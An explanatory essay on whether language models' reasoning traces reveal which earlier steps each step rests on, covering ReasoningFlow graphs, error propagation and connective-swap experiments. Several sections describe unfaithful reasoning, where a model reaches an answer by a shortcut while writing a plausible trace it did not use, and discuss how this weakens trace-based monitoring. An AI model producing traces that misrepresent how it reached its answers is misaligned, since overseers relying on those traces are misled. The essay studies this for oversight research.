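# Whether language models' multi-step arguments track which earlier claims support each step

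## What it means for one step of an argument to rest on another

When asked a hard question, many current language models write out their working before giving an answer. This working is called a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. It reads like an argument, with some sentences stating facts, others drawing conclusions, and words such as "so" and "therefore" suggesting which conclusions come from which facts. People who supervise these models would like to learn from the trace why the model answered as it did. Whether they can depends on what it means for one sentence in a trace to rest on another, which can be understood in more than one way.

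### How a model writes an argument

The model produces a trace one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt (the text it received, including the question) and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. So when the model writes its fortieth sentence, the previous thirty-nine are all available to it word for word. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, treat each sentence or clause as one *step* and point out that a step can use only the prompt and the steps before it.

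However, knowing that all thirty-nine sentences are available reveals little about which ones the model uses. It could draw on all of them, on two, or on none and work from the prompt instead. The finished text can look the same in every case.

A *debate transcript* is produced in the same way, but by two models that take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question. A *judge* (a person or another model) reads the speeches and decides who won. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do, hoping that a flaw is easier to see once an opponent has pointed it out. Each debater writes its speech token by token with the earlier speeches available, so a sentence can support an earlier claim from its own side or attack one from the other side.

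### The museum tickets

Here is a short trace of the kind a model might write when someone asks what a museum trip will cost.

1. A ticket costs £12.
2. Five people are going.
3. The museum opens at ten.
4. Therefore the tickets cost £60.
5. Groups get 10% off.
6. So the group pays £54.

What does step 4 rest on? A logician, a linguist and someone studying the model's behaviour could each give a different answer.

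Logicians look for *logical links*. An earlier claim has a logical link to a later one if the earlier claim, supposing it is true, helps make the later one true or likely. Step 4 has logical links from steps 1 and 2, because 5 × £12 = £60. It has none from step 3, because the tickets would cost the same if the museum opened at noon. The smallest group of earlier steps needed to justify a step is its *premise set*, which for step 4 is {1, 2}. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adopts two requirements for such a set from earlier work on checking model reasoning. The set must be complete, giving enough information to tell whether the step is correct, and minimal, so that dropping any member makes it incomplete. The set {1, 2, 3} is complete but not minimal, because it would still be complete without step 3.

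Liu and colleagues write $q; S \vdash A_i$ when step $A_i$ can be derived locally from the prompt $q$ and a set $S$ of earlier steps. They look for a minimal $S$, meaning one with no smaller subset that would also suffice. A step can have more than one minimal set. Step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5 (£60 less 10%). It also follows from steps 1, 2 and 5 (5 × £12 × 0.9) if one allows both multiplications at once, in which case step 4 is not needed. A model can take either route, and both give £54.

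The linguist looks for *stated links*, the support relations that the text signals. A signal can be a *connective* (a word or phrase such as "because", "therefore" or "however" that marks how two statements relate), an explicit reference such as "by step 2", or placement. Step 4 opens with "Therefore" and comes straight after step 3, so read literally, the opening time is the reason for the price. Sensible readers will reject that reading, but only because they can do the sum and find better premises two lines up. In a long proof on an unfamiliar subject, they may be unable to do this.

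*Causal links* are a property of the model's behaviour. An earlier step has a causal link to a later one if changing the earlier step changes what the model writes later. An experimenter has to intervene to find these links, because reading the argument does not reveal them. Suppose she replaces step 4 with "Therefore the tickets cost £70", leaves step 5 alone, and has the model write step 6 again. If step 6 becomes £63, which is £70 less 10%, the model used step 4. If it stays at £54, the model got its figure without step 4, perhaps from steps 1, 2 and 5, or from the question, which may well have contained the same numbers. Models can also respond less neatly, for example by stopping to object that 5 × 12 is 60. Researchers have other methods too, such as hiding a sentence from the model or rerunning the rest of the trace many times.

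A causal link can exist where the other two are absent. For example, the word "ten" in step 3 could make "10%" a little more likely in step 5, and a reader could not detect this from the text alone.

The order of writing also constrains causal links, but not the other two kinds. For example, a model might write, "The tickets cost £60, because five people are going at £12 each." The reason logically supports the claim, and "because" marks that support explicitly. But the model wrote "£60" first, so the words after "because" cannot have caused it, though the model may have done the multiplication internally beforehand. Lee and colleagues observe that well-organised human texts often have these backward dependencies, while causal dependencies in generated traces run only from left to right.

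### Why a correct chain does not show the route

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built something very close to the ticket test in miniature. They trained small models from scratch on chains of arithmetic such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

where numbers wrap round after 96, so that −1 becomes 96. The middle expression does the job of step 4. Call the starting expression $e_1$ and the middle one $e_2$. Let $f_1$ be the rule that turns the start into the middle, and $f_2$ the rule that turns the middle into the answer. A model that reasons *stepwise* gives the answer $f_2(e_2)$, whatever the starting expression was. A *skip-step* model gives $f_2(f_1(e_1))$ and ignores the middle expression it has just written.

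These are the same number in a correct chain, so we cannot tell the two models apart from correct chains alone. We can tell them apart by replacing the 18 with a random number, because only the stepwise model's answer will change to match.

Whether a model learned stepwise or skip-step reasoning depended on its training data. Wang and colleagues corrupted a share of the middle expressions, and some of the starting ones, but kept the final answers correct for the original sums. With little corruption, the models learned to reason stepwise. Above a threshold, they switched to skip-step reasoning but still wrote a middle expression every time. This makes sense because a model learns to predict the next token from whatever predicts it best, and a middle expression that is often wrong is a poor guide to the answer.

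More surprisingly, the models learned to use the middle step even when the data had no corruption. Either rule would then have predicted every answer perfectly, so the data didn't require them to use that step. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that training favours the simpler rule, which takes one operation instead of two. These were three-layer models doing one kind of sum, so the thresholds should not be applied to large models. But a correct chain is ambiguous whatever the model's size, because the ambiguity is a matter of logic.

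### How text signals support, and how often it doesn't

Linguists use the term *coherence relation* for a relation, such as cause, contrast or elaboration, that connects two stretches of text into a coherent whole. Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024), in *eRST*, illustrate it with an example from earlier work, "Max fell. John pushed him." Readers take the push to be the cause of the fall, although it comes second and no word marks it as a cause. If the writer had added "because", the connective would be *explicit*. Here it is *implicit*, meaning that a reader could supply it. Readers do so partly because they assume that a writer's sentences are relevant to one another, an assumption the philosopher Paul Grice built into his cooperative principle.

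The word "cause" is ambiguous here. In "Max fell because John pushed him", the cause is an event in the world, whereas a causal link between two steps of a trace concerns how the text was written, and neither implies the other. "Because" can also introduce evidence, as in "Max must have fallen, because his knees are muddy", where the mud did not cause the fall. Zeldes and colleagues describe a framework, the Cognitive approach to Coherence Relations, that separates objective relations from subjective ones for roughly this reason. It also treats connectives as instructions that guide the reader towards a relation, which seems right, although these instructions can be wrong or vague.

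Several research traditions have tried to record these relations. Rhetorical Structure Theory (William Mann and Sandra Thompson, 1988) arranges a whole text as a tree in which less prominent parts (satellites) attach to more prominent ones (nuclei). *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019) instead marks relations in newspaper articles pair by pair, based on the connective present or one a reader could insert.

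Writers often leave the relation between two sentences unmarked. In *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, Webber, Prasad and colleagues count 7,330 explicit relations between sentences and 15,544 implicit ones. Within sentences, they count 16,905 explicit relations and 6,188 implicit ones. The counts between sentences are more relevant here because steps in a trace are often whole sentences, but the treebank's newspaper prose is a poor guide to how often a model writes "so".

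An explicit connective does not always show what a step rests on either. Webber and colleagues note that "since" can give a reason, a time, or both, and that "so" can mark a purpose or a result. A connective such as "therefore" shows the type of relation but not how far back its premises lie, which was the problem with step 4.

Zeldes and colleagues list seven types of signal besides connectives that can help identify a link, including layout, pronouns that refer back, and repeated or related words. With these included, the stated links in the ticket trace are less clear than they first seemed. "Therefore" and its position point to step 3, but "the tickets" in step 4 points back to "a ticket" in step 1. So even stated links, the only kind supposed to be on the page, take some interpreting.

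This kind of interpretation is hard for both people and models. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model of that year, a document and two passages from it, and had it choose which of 17 relations held between them. On English texts, it matched the human label about 46% of the time. Newer models may do better. The human labels are also open to dispute. For Rhetorical Structure Theory, Zeldes and colleagues cite an agreement score between human annotators of only 0.571 on which relation holds.

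For arguments in particular, the usual picture is an *argument graph*, a diagram with claims as points and arrows for support or attack. Argument mining is the field that extracts such graphs from essays, scientific papers, political debates and the like. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, assembled seven collections of this sort, with 23,756 support relations and 3,139 conflicts between them. They distinguish four shapes:

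- *Linked* premises support a conclusion together. Steps 1 and 2 are linked, because the price without the head count gives no total.
- *Convergent* premises each support the conclusion independently. If the museum's website also quoted £60 for five people, that quotation would converge with the sum on step 4.
- In a *serial* argument one conclusion becomes a premise for the next, as step 4 does for step 6.
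- In a *divergent* argument one premise supports several conclusions. The head count would do this if the trace went on to book a table for five.

Refuting one of two linked premises removes the conclusion's support, but if the premises are convergent, the other still supports it, so a debate judge needs to know which kind they are. The logical graph of the ticket trace has arrows from 1 and 2 to 4, and from 4 and 5 to 6, but none to or from 3. A graph based only on the position of "therefore" would have an arrow from 3 to 4. A graph of the causal links might have either kind of arrow, or neither.

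### What an overseer can and cannot check

A judge who has only the text of an argument can check the links stated in it. She can work out which earlier claims a "therefore" refers to and ask whether the conclusion follows from them. That may be nearly enough for a debate, because she wants to know which answer is right, and an argument's soundness doesn't depend on what led the debater to write it.

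Monitoring a model through its trace is more demanding. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, reports growing interest in such monitoring but warns that nothing guarantees a trace is faithful to the process behind the answer. A faithful trace reflects how the model reached its answer, so faithfulness depends on causal links. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information relevant to the answer should flow from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer. If the model takes a shortcut from prompt to answer, the trace may still look plausible, but it no longer represents the computation that produced the answer.

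So a model can give a valid argument that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Suppose the ticket model is a skip-step reasoner that gets £54 directly from the question. Every figure in its trace is correct and the group does owe £54, but an overseer who approved the answer because step 4 checked out would be relying on a step the model never used.

An invalid argument can also accurately report how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model itself mistakenly writes £70 at step 4, then takes 10% off to get £63. The bill is wrong, but the trace shows how the model got it, and an overseer who corrects step 4 will probably correct the answer. Under the evaluation instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging faithfulness, a trace with factual errors can count as faithful, and one that is correct in every step can count as unfaithful, for instance because the model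 chose its answer first and wrote the reasons afterwards. The instructions are for a model that sees the problem, the trace and the answer, but this is hard to judge without changing a step to see what happens. They also treat logically weak steps as a possible sign of unfaithfulness, which conflates logical and causal links.

Liu and colleagues tested whether correct answers indicate faithful traces. They estimated how much each step depends on earlier steps outside its premise set, and counted that dependence as unfaithful. Across mathematical problems and questions that require combining several facts, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was correct. It was more consistently associated with the model's uncertainty, which was greater when the answer depended on steps outside its premise set.

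## Mapping the support links written into long reasoning traces

The museum trace had six steps, and a reader could find the premises of each one in a few seconds. Real traces can be much longer. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, writes about 456 steps on average for a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Someone has to identify the links between steps in a trace that long before anyone can ask which steps support the answer.

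Lee and colleagues built ReasoningFlow to map the support links in reasoning traces. It turns a trace into a graph whose points are steps. Every arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one and has one of 14 labels. A step is usually a sentence, but they split a sentence when its parts serve different functions. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two steps, a result and a plan.

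### The labels

Each step gets one of eight labels. The three main ones are *Reasoning* (deriving something new), *Planning* (stating what comes next) and *Reflection* (judging earlier steps). The other five cover special cases such as recalled facts, assumptions and conclusions. The user's question counts as *Context*.

Here is an invented second attempt at the museum problem, labelled using the scheme. The question gives the ticket price, the head count and the discount.

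| Step | Text | Label | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First I need the full price. | Planning | *proceed* from the question |
| 2 | Five tickets at £12 come to £50. | Reasoning | *execute* from 1, *infer* from the question |
| 3 | Let me double-check that. | Planning | *verify* from 2 |
| 4 | Five times £12 is £60, not £50. | Reasoning | *execute* from 3, *attack* from 2, *infer* from the question |
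| 5 | I was careless there. | Reflection | *negative* from 2 |
| 6 | With 10% off, the group pays £54. | Conclusion | *infer* from 4 and from the question |

Of the 14 links, *infer* is the closest to what a logician means by support, because it runs from a premise to a result. *Execute* connects a plan to the step that carries it out, *verify* connects a claim to the decision to check it, and *attack* connects a claim to a later step that contradicts or corrects it. The *support* label applies only to a step that reaches an earlier result again by an independent route.

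Step 2 has an *infer* link from the question even though £50 does not follow from it, because annotators record what a step draws on, whether or not the step uses it correctly. These are therefore stated links, although annotators interpret the text generously to find them. They are looking for a premise set, so they can ignore a misplaced "therefore".

In a 2025 preview of the scheme, Lee and colleagues gave two more rules for drawing links. The linked steps must explain every pronoun and symbol in the later step, so some links come from definitions. If the trace has made the same statement several times, annotators follow the local reference if there is one and otherwise choose the earliest statement. This convention is sensible, but the model may well have copied the statement from a later repetition.

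### Why schemes for human prose did not fit

Rhetorical Structure Theory does not allow crossing links in its trees. Links between steps in a trace often cross, and Lee and colleagues calculate that they would have to delete about 42.6% of theirs to satisfy that rule. The Penn Discourse Treebank relies on connectives, and no English connective corresponds to the link between a result and the plan it prompts. The graphs used in argument mining usually lead to one main claim and seldom mark hypothetical reasoning. These schemes also have few ways to represent writers checking their own calculations, because published articles and essays rarely contain such checks.

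ReasoningFlow labels inference more coarsely than Rhetorical Structure Theory does. Its single *infer* label covers relations that the older theory divides into background, cause, explanation, summary and condition. Lee and colleagues merged them partly because a checker would verify them all in the same way.

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) still uses an older scheme. It labels the sentences of a trace with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's parts of an argument, such as claim, data and warrant (the principle that connects the data to the claim). Kim and Yang had to add two labels for self-monitoring, which suggests that the original scheme left a gap. Their classifier did worst on warrants (0.547 out of 1), because warrants are often implicit. They score only individual sentences and transitions between neighbouring sentences, so their method cannot show that a step depends on something forty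 lines earlier.

### How well people and models agree on the links

Lee and colleagues first tested whether people could apply their scheme consistently. Four of them labelled 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two people working separately on each trace. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.89 for step labels and 0.92 for links, which is high for this sort of work. However, the annotators had also devised the scheme, and one of them had already divided the traces into steps, so they could not disagree about where a step begins. People new to the scheme who worked from undivided traces might agree less.

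They then gave 252 prompts to five open-weight models, producing 1,260 traces with about 247,700 steps. The prompts were 30 AIME problems, 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, and 24 debatable statements such as "We should prohibit flag burning". Three of the models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) are reasoning models, trained to write long traces before answering; DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B are not. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might behave differently.

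There were too many steps to label by hand, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the earlier steps that each one drew on. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of five candidates at finding these links, but its F1 score against the hand-labelled traces was only 0.646. F1 combines the share of the model's links that the humans had also drawn with the share of the humans' links that the model found. If those two shares were equal, about 35% of the model's links would be wrong, and it would miss about 35% of the real ones. Some of these mistakes may be mild, such as an arrow between the right steps with the wrong label. On alpha, which allows a direct comparison with people, the model scored 0.68 and people scored 0.92.

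Even that overstates the quality of part of the dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to respond for 289 of the traces, so Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 0.583 on links, for everything in those traces.

They also report a much better F1 for links, 0.869, but from an easier test. One person edited whatever looked wrong in the model's finished graphs for 30 traces, and the score compares the graphs before and after editing. A reviewer may leave a plausible link alone even if she would never have drawn it, and she may easily overlook a missing one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with labels made from scratch would probably give a lower score.

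*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which maps the reasoning of models that diagnose patients, found a similar gap. A physician reviewed 30 graphs drawn by a model and found no invented links. But when a second model redrew 20 of the graphs from the same traces, the average similarity between the two versions was only 0.593, compared with 0.825 in a test of agreement between repeated extractions. So people can find a graph acceptable even when another competent reader would have drawn a rather different one. Of the two ReasoningFlow scores, 0.646 is therefore more informative about which earlier claims support a step.

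### Few links, many corrections

Across all the models and tasks, the average step has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links, a narrow range given that average trace length varies from about 29 to about 456 steps. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* reports a similar figure of about 1.26 links per step. If this is right, a checker can usually judge a step by looking at one or two others, which premise-recovery checkers try to exploit. However, Lee and colleagues asked their labeller for the smallest sufficient set of sources, so the low count is partly a result of the method. The count is also weak evidence of how many earlier steps influenced the model, since the links match poorly with causal scores obtained by hiding sentences from it.

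The reasoning models re-examine a recent step about 19 times per trace and check a finished answer about 6 times. Lee and colleagues looked at cases where the model explicitly replaced a step with a corrected version. A judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements correct. The replacements were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). The corrections therefore helped overall, but if the judge is right, most of the replaced steps were already correct.

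A model's comments on its own steps also give some indication of whether those steps are correct. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model commented on approvingly were correct, against 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it rejected. "Wait, no" in a trace is therefore a reason to recheck the step, though only just over half of the rejected steps were wrong.

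### Where the errors go

To follow errors through the graphs, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct. They showed it only the earlier steps within two links of the one it was judging. They then traced the links forward from each step it flagged as wrong.

In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of errors did not contribute to any answer, 6.0% contributed to a correct answer and 14.4% contributed to a wrong one. Step 2 in the museum table belongs to the first group, because the £54 comes from step 4 and does not depend on the £50.

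These percentages are unweighted averages over six combinations of model and dataset, which range from 61 errors for GPT-oss on AIME to 3,398 for QwQ on GPQA. Pooling all 8,134 errors instead gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

The averaging also explains an apparent mistake. Lee and colleagues state that 32.8% of the errors that reached an answer reached a correct one, but dividing the averages, 6.0 by 20.4, gives about 29%. They calculated the ratio separately for each of the six cases and then averaged the results. The pooled figure is 34.9%.

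These three numbers are not very reliable, because the split between harmless and harmful errors depends heavily on which model labels the links. When Lee and colleagues relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini, the share of errors feeding into a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share feeding into a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Among errors that reached an answer, the harmless proportion therefore rose from about a third to about nine in ten.

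The flagged errors are also unreliable. In a manual check of 153 of them, 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were "somewhat" errors and 19.6% were not errors. If the judge wrongly flags a sound step on the way to a correct answer, that step would count as a harmless error. Only 6.0% of flagged errors fall into that category, so false alarms could account for a large part of it.

The finding that most errors go unused is more robust. GPT-5.1's relabelling barely changed it (89.7% against 89.3%). A single missed link can cut an error off from the answer and make it look unused, but Lee and colleagues attributed only three of the 30 unused errors they inspected to a missing link. In most of the others, the model had abandoned the approach, corrected itself or rejected the assumption that the step depended on. Because the sample is small, missing links could plausibly explain as many as a quarter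 of the apparently unused errors, but even then around 60% of all errors would be unused.

### What this means for a strict checker

Some methods generate several traces for a question and discard any that contains an error. This made sense for short chains in which every step led to the next. But in Lee and colleagues' GPQA traces, the judge flagged an average of about 17 errors per trace for QwQ, 15 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 for GPT-oss. Unless a few traces contain most of these errors, a strict checker would reject nearly every trace, including many with correct answers.

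A better checker would follow the links back from the answer and examine only the steps it reaches. For QwQ on GPQA, this would cut the flagged errors from about 17 per trace to about 3, and roughly two thirds of the remaining errors would lead to a wrong answer. However, this checker depends on the links being right.

Errors may often affect answers even when most errors are unused, because the percentages count errors rather than traces. If a trace has nine abandoned mistakes and one that the answer relies on, 90% of its errors are unused and the answer may still be wrong. The percentage of unused errors also varies between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, only 34% of errors on AIME and 39% on GPQA were unused. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 90% and 29%.

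"Unused" describes only the text, so an abandoned error might still have influenced the model in a way that no stated link records. Errors at the very start may be especially hard to recover from. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a model an opening step whose reasoning was sound except for its final number, which was off by 1 or 10. Such an error could carry through the trace and make the final answer substantially less accurate.

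### Predicting failure with cheaper labels

ReasoningFlow's labels cost about $2,600 in model fees. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller labeller, Llama-3.1-8B, to test whether the structure of a trace indicates if its answer is right. They split traces into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and showed the labeller every pair of steps. For each pair, it chose one of five relations (inference, background, observation, reflection on the reasoning process, or repetition) or "none", and rated the strength of the link from 0 to 10. A trace with 62 steps, the average for one of their models, has up to 1,891 pairs.

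They then trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to predict whether the final answer was correct. The graph included the positions of the steps and the types and strengths of the links, but none of the text. On GPQA traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, the network was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for a predictor using only the length of the trace and 68.2% for an earlier method that arranges traces as trees. For two other models, the network beat the length-only predictor by 7.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

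So the labels contain some information about failure beyond the length of the trace. That information seems to depend on the link types, since accuracy fell to 66.1% when every link had the same type. The individual ablations are noisy, though. Hiding only the inference label lowered accuracy to 63.0%, which is below the accuracy with all the types hidden.

The graphs were almost useless for locating mistakes. A related network trained to find faulty steps identified only 7.9% of the steps that a judge model had marked as wrong. Banfi and colleagues suggest that an error such as a bad calculation occurs within a step and doesn't change its links to other steps. In the museum table, step 2 would have the same premises whether it gave £50 or £60.

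### How far to trust the links

Banfi and colleagues checked a small sample of their labels. Three annotators (one of the authors, an outsider and a Claude model) labelled 95 pairs from three traces, and their majority verdict matched Llama's label 85.3% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with ReasoningFlow's 0.646 because the tests were very different. Banfi and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of pairs from most of Llama's label categories, whereas in ReasoningFlow Gemini had to find a few real links among a great many possible ones.

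Even rare mistakes add up when there are so many pairs. The annotators found a relation in three of the 19 sampled pairs that Llama had called unrelated. At that rate, the graph of a trace with 1,500 pairs labeled "none" would lack more than 200 links. The missing links may mostly be loose ones, since the annotators called none of the three an inference. But 19 pairs are far too few to estimate the rate properly, so nobody knows how complete these graphs are.

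Successful prediction doesn't show that the links are accurate either. If Llama tends to mark spurious links in rambling traces, and rambling traces tend to end in wrong answers, those links would help the network predict failure even though the linked claims don't support the steps.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, had to choose a labeller for a similar purpose, training models to leave out steps that later reasoning doesn't need. They note that step dependencies have no ground truth, so they compared two candidates with the consensus of three stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the consensus on 77.0% of possible links and Qwen3-32B on only 41.9%. On all four mathematics benchmarks, the trained models were more accurate and wrote less with Haiku's labels than with Qwen's. Bad labels therefore make the trained models worse, although Zhou and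 colleagues did not tune the training separately for each labeller.

Agreement among models is still a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models debate graphs of which errors led to which failures in AI agents' traces. They kept the 100 traces out of 150 on which the models reached consensus, presumably the easier ones. Even so, the graphs' overall similarity score against versions curated by human experts was 71.5.

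Totals seem to vary less between labellers than individual links do. Using three different labellers, Zhou and colleagues found that 43.2%, 43.3% and 42.7% of their untrained model's solutions contained work that led nowhere. The total of unused errors in ReasoningFlow was similarly stable, even though the two labellers disagreed about what the remaining errors did. An overseer could reasonably use such labels to compare models or to decide which traces to read first, but she should read the steps after a particular error before dismissing it as unused.

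## What words like "therefore" and "because" do in model reasoning

ReasoningFlow's annotators could ignore a misplaced "therefore", but the word may still have affected what the model wrote next, because a model continues from its own earlier text. In the museum trace, the model wrote "Therefore" before "the tickets cost £60", so the word may have helped produce the conclusion as well as introduce it. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (Park and Lei, 2026) tested how much such words matter by replacing one connective in a trace and letting the model continue from there.

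### Where models are unsure what to write

Park and Lei chose connectives partly because models are often unsure which one to write. Researchers measure this uncertainty with *entropy*. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in units called nats is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

It is zero when one token is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

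Suppose that after "The museum opens at ten" the model gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.4, "But" 0.3, "So" 0.2 and "If" 0.1. The entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats. A few tokens later, after "Therefore the tickets cost £", it gives "60" a probability of 0.99 and "50" a probability of 0.01, so the entropy is 0.06 nats.

Most tokens in a real trace are predictable, like the £60. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "thus", "because", "wait", "suppose" and "assume". Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest.

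They called the uncertain tokens *forking tokens* because they think the model settles the direction of its reasoning at these points. In one test, they made the model's choices less random only at uncertain positions, and its scores fell much further than when they did the same everywhere else. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on just the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with training on every token, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME. But these tests covered uncertain tokens of every kind, so they provide little evidence about connectives in particular.

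The term "forking token" originally meant a token that would change the outcome if it were replaced with another likely token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used it this way in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They looked for forks in the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by having it finish the text many times from each alternative. Some forks were unsurprising. For example, if the model writes that the current year is 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. But they also found forks at punctuation marks, spaces and the choice between "that" and "who".

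These two definitions don't always cover the same tokens. If the model gives similar probabilities to "so", "thus" and "hence", the entropy is high, but the outcome may be the same whichever it picks. High entropy at connectives therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that they matter.

Park and Lei tested two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles and found that connectives were overrepresented among the most uncertain tokens. Connectives made up 4.05% of Gemma's tokens overall but 23.4% of its most uncertain 1%, which is 5.8 times their overall share. For Phi, the figures were 6.73% and 13.5%, or 2.0 times. In both models, more than three quarters of the most uncertain 1% were not connectives.

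### Swapping one connective

Park and Lei listed connectives in ten classes, such as causal, contrast and condition. They replaced one connective in each chain with a random one from the list and compared the final answers. The chains on ZebraLogic divided as follows.

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the swap | 23.4% | 16.3% |
| Wrong before the swap | 9.8% | 50.5% |

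Of the chains that had been correct, 41.1% (16.3 out of 39.7) became incorrect, while 16.2% of those that had been incorrect became correct. Park and Lei conclude that far more connectives can make a correct chain incorrect than can correct an incorrect one.

Much of the 41.1% may come from answers changing in both directions. Suppose a swap only sent the model down a different route that was no better or worse on average. About as many wrong answers would turn right as right answers would turn wrong, and overall accuracy would hardly change. Accuracy fell from 39.7% to 33.2%, a net loss of 6.5 points. Park and Lei do not name the model behind these figures, but both of their 4-billion-parameter models start from a similar accuracy on ZebraLogic (38.8%). A small model that fails most of these puzzles probably changes its answers easily.

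The ZebraLogic test also lacks a comparison with other words. Park and Lei made that comparison on deductive questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing a connective with a random one derailed 22.8% of correct chains, while replacing an uncertain non-connective token with a random token derailed 13.0%. Replacing a connective with another of the same class, such as "but" with "however", derailed 21.7%.

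### Is it the word's meaning or its position?

Park and Lei believe that connectives steer the logic of the argument. If that fully explained their results, changing "but" to "however" should have been nearly harmless, because both words signal a contrast, but it did almost as much damage as a random connective. The gap between 21.7% and 22.8% is also small enough to be chance. They give no error bars, but with a test set of 1,000 questions, each figure could easily be off by two or three points.

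A simple explanation is that any unexpected word at the start of a new step can change how the model continues. Park and Lei partly accept this, since they describe connective positions as brittle points that amplify small disturbances. If so, a "therefore" could greatly affect the answer without the model using the word's meaning.

Their same-class swaps are an unreliable test of meaning because words in the same class often differ in meaning. The causal class contains both "therefore" and "because", but replacing the first with the second turns "Therefore the tickets cost £60" into "Because the tickets cost £60". The conclusion becomes a premise, and the model has to finish a different sentence. The temporal class has the same problem, since it contains both "before" and "after". Some of the 21.7% may therefore come from real changes in the argument.

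The comparison with other tokens is also flawed. A model may ignore a random token in the middle of a sentence as a typing error, whereas a wrong connective usually leaves a readable sentence with a different meaning. Replacing connectives with random tokens would have helped separate the effect of the position from the effect of the replacement, but Park and Lei report no such test.

Other experiments show that words with little relevant meaning can change what a model writes. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) gives a single example, in which a model recommended a different chess move after "analyze the step" than after "analyze the position". Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied the effect systematically in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, using four models of up to 27 billion parameters. They deleted one earlier word at a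 time and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" changed it from "complete" to "significant".

Jiang and colleagues then asked the same model whether deleting the word would make a difference. Depending on the model and benchmark, it wrongly answered no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of the words that had changed its prediction. Human annotators judged 87% of 150 such words to be superfluous to the reasoning. Many of the changes may be trivial. In one case, with "and" in place, "complete" had a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order. But they also found that suppressing one influential, apparently irrelevant word in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 8.9 points, so some of these words do affect answers.

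Park and Lei's best evidence that a connective's meaning matters comes from the wrong chains that swapping a connective repaired. For Gemma-3-4b-it on BIG-Bench Hard, the most successful swaps changed the logical relation. Replacing a causal connective with one that introduces an example repaired 38.6% of wrong chains, and replacing it with a contrast repaired 26.9%. The original connective was causal in 61.0% of the repairs that changed its class. Park and Lei's explanation is that the model had written "therefore" too early, and that "for example" or "unless" stopped it from committing to a bad conclusion.

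This is plausible, and it would be a real effect of the word's meaning. But 61.0% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the swapped connectives were originally causal. If about 60% were, the figure would not set causal words apart from other connectives. The repair rates are also the highest among up to 90 possible changes from one class to another, and some of those could have high rates by chance, especially since the questions are multiple choice. Park and Lei don't report how many chains each rate is based on or the repair rate for swaps within a class.

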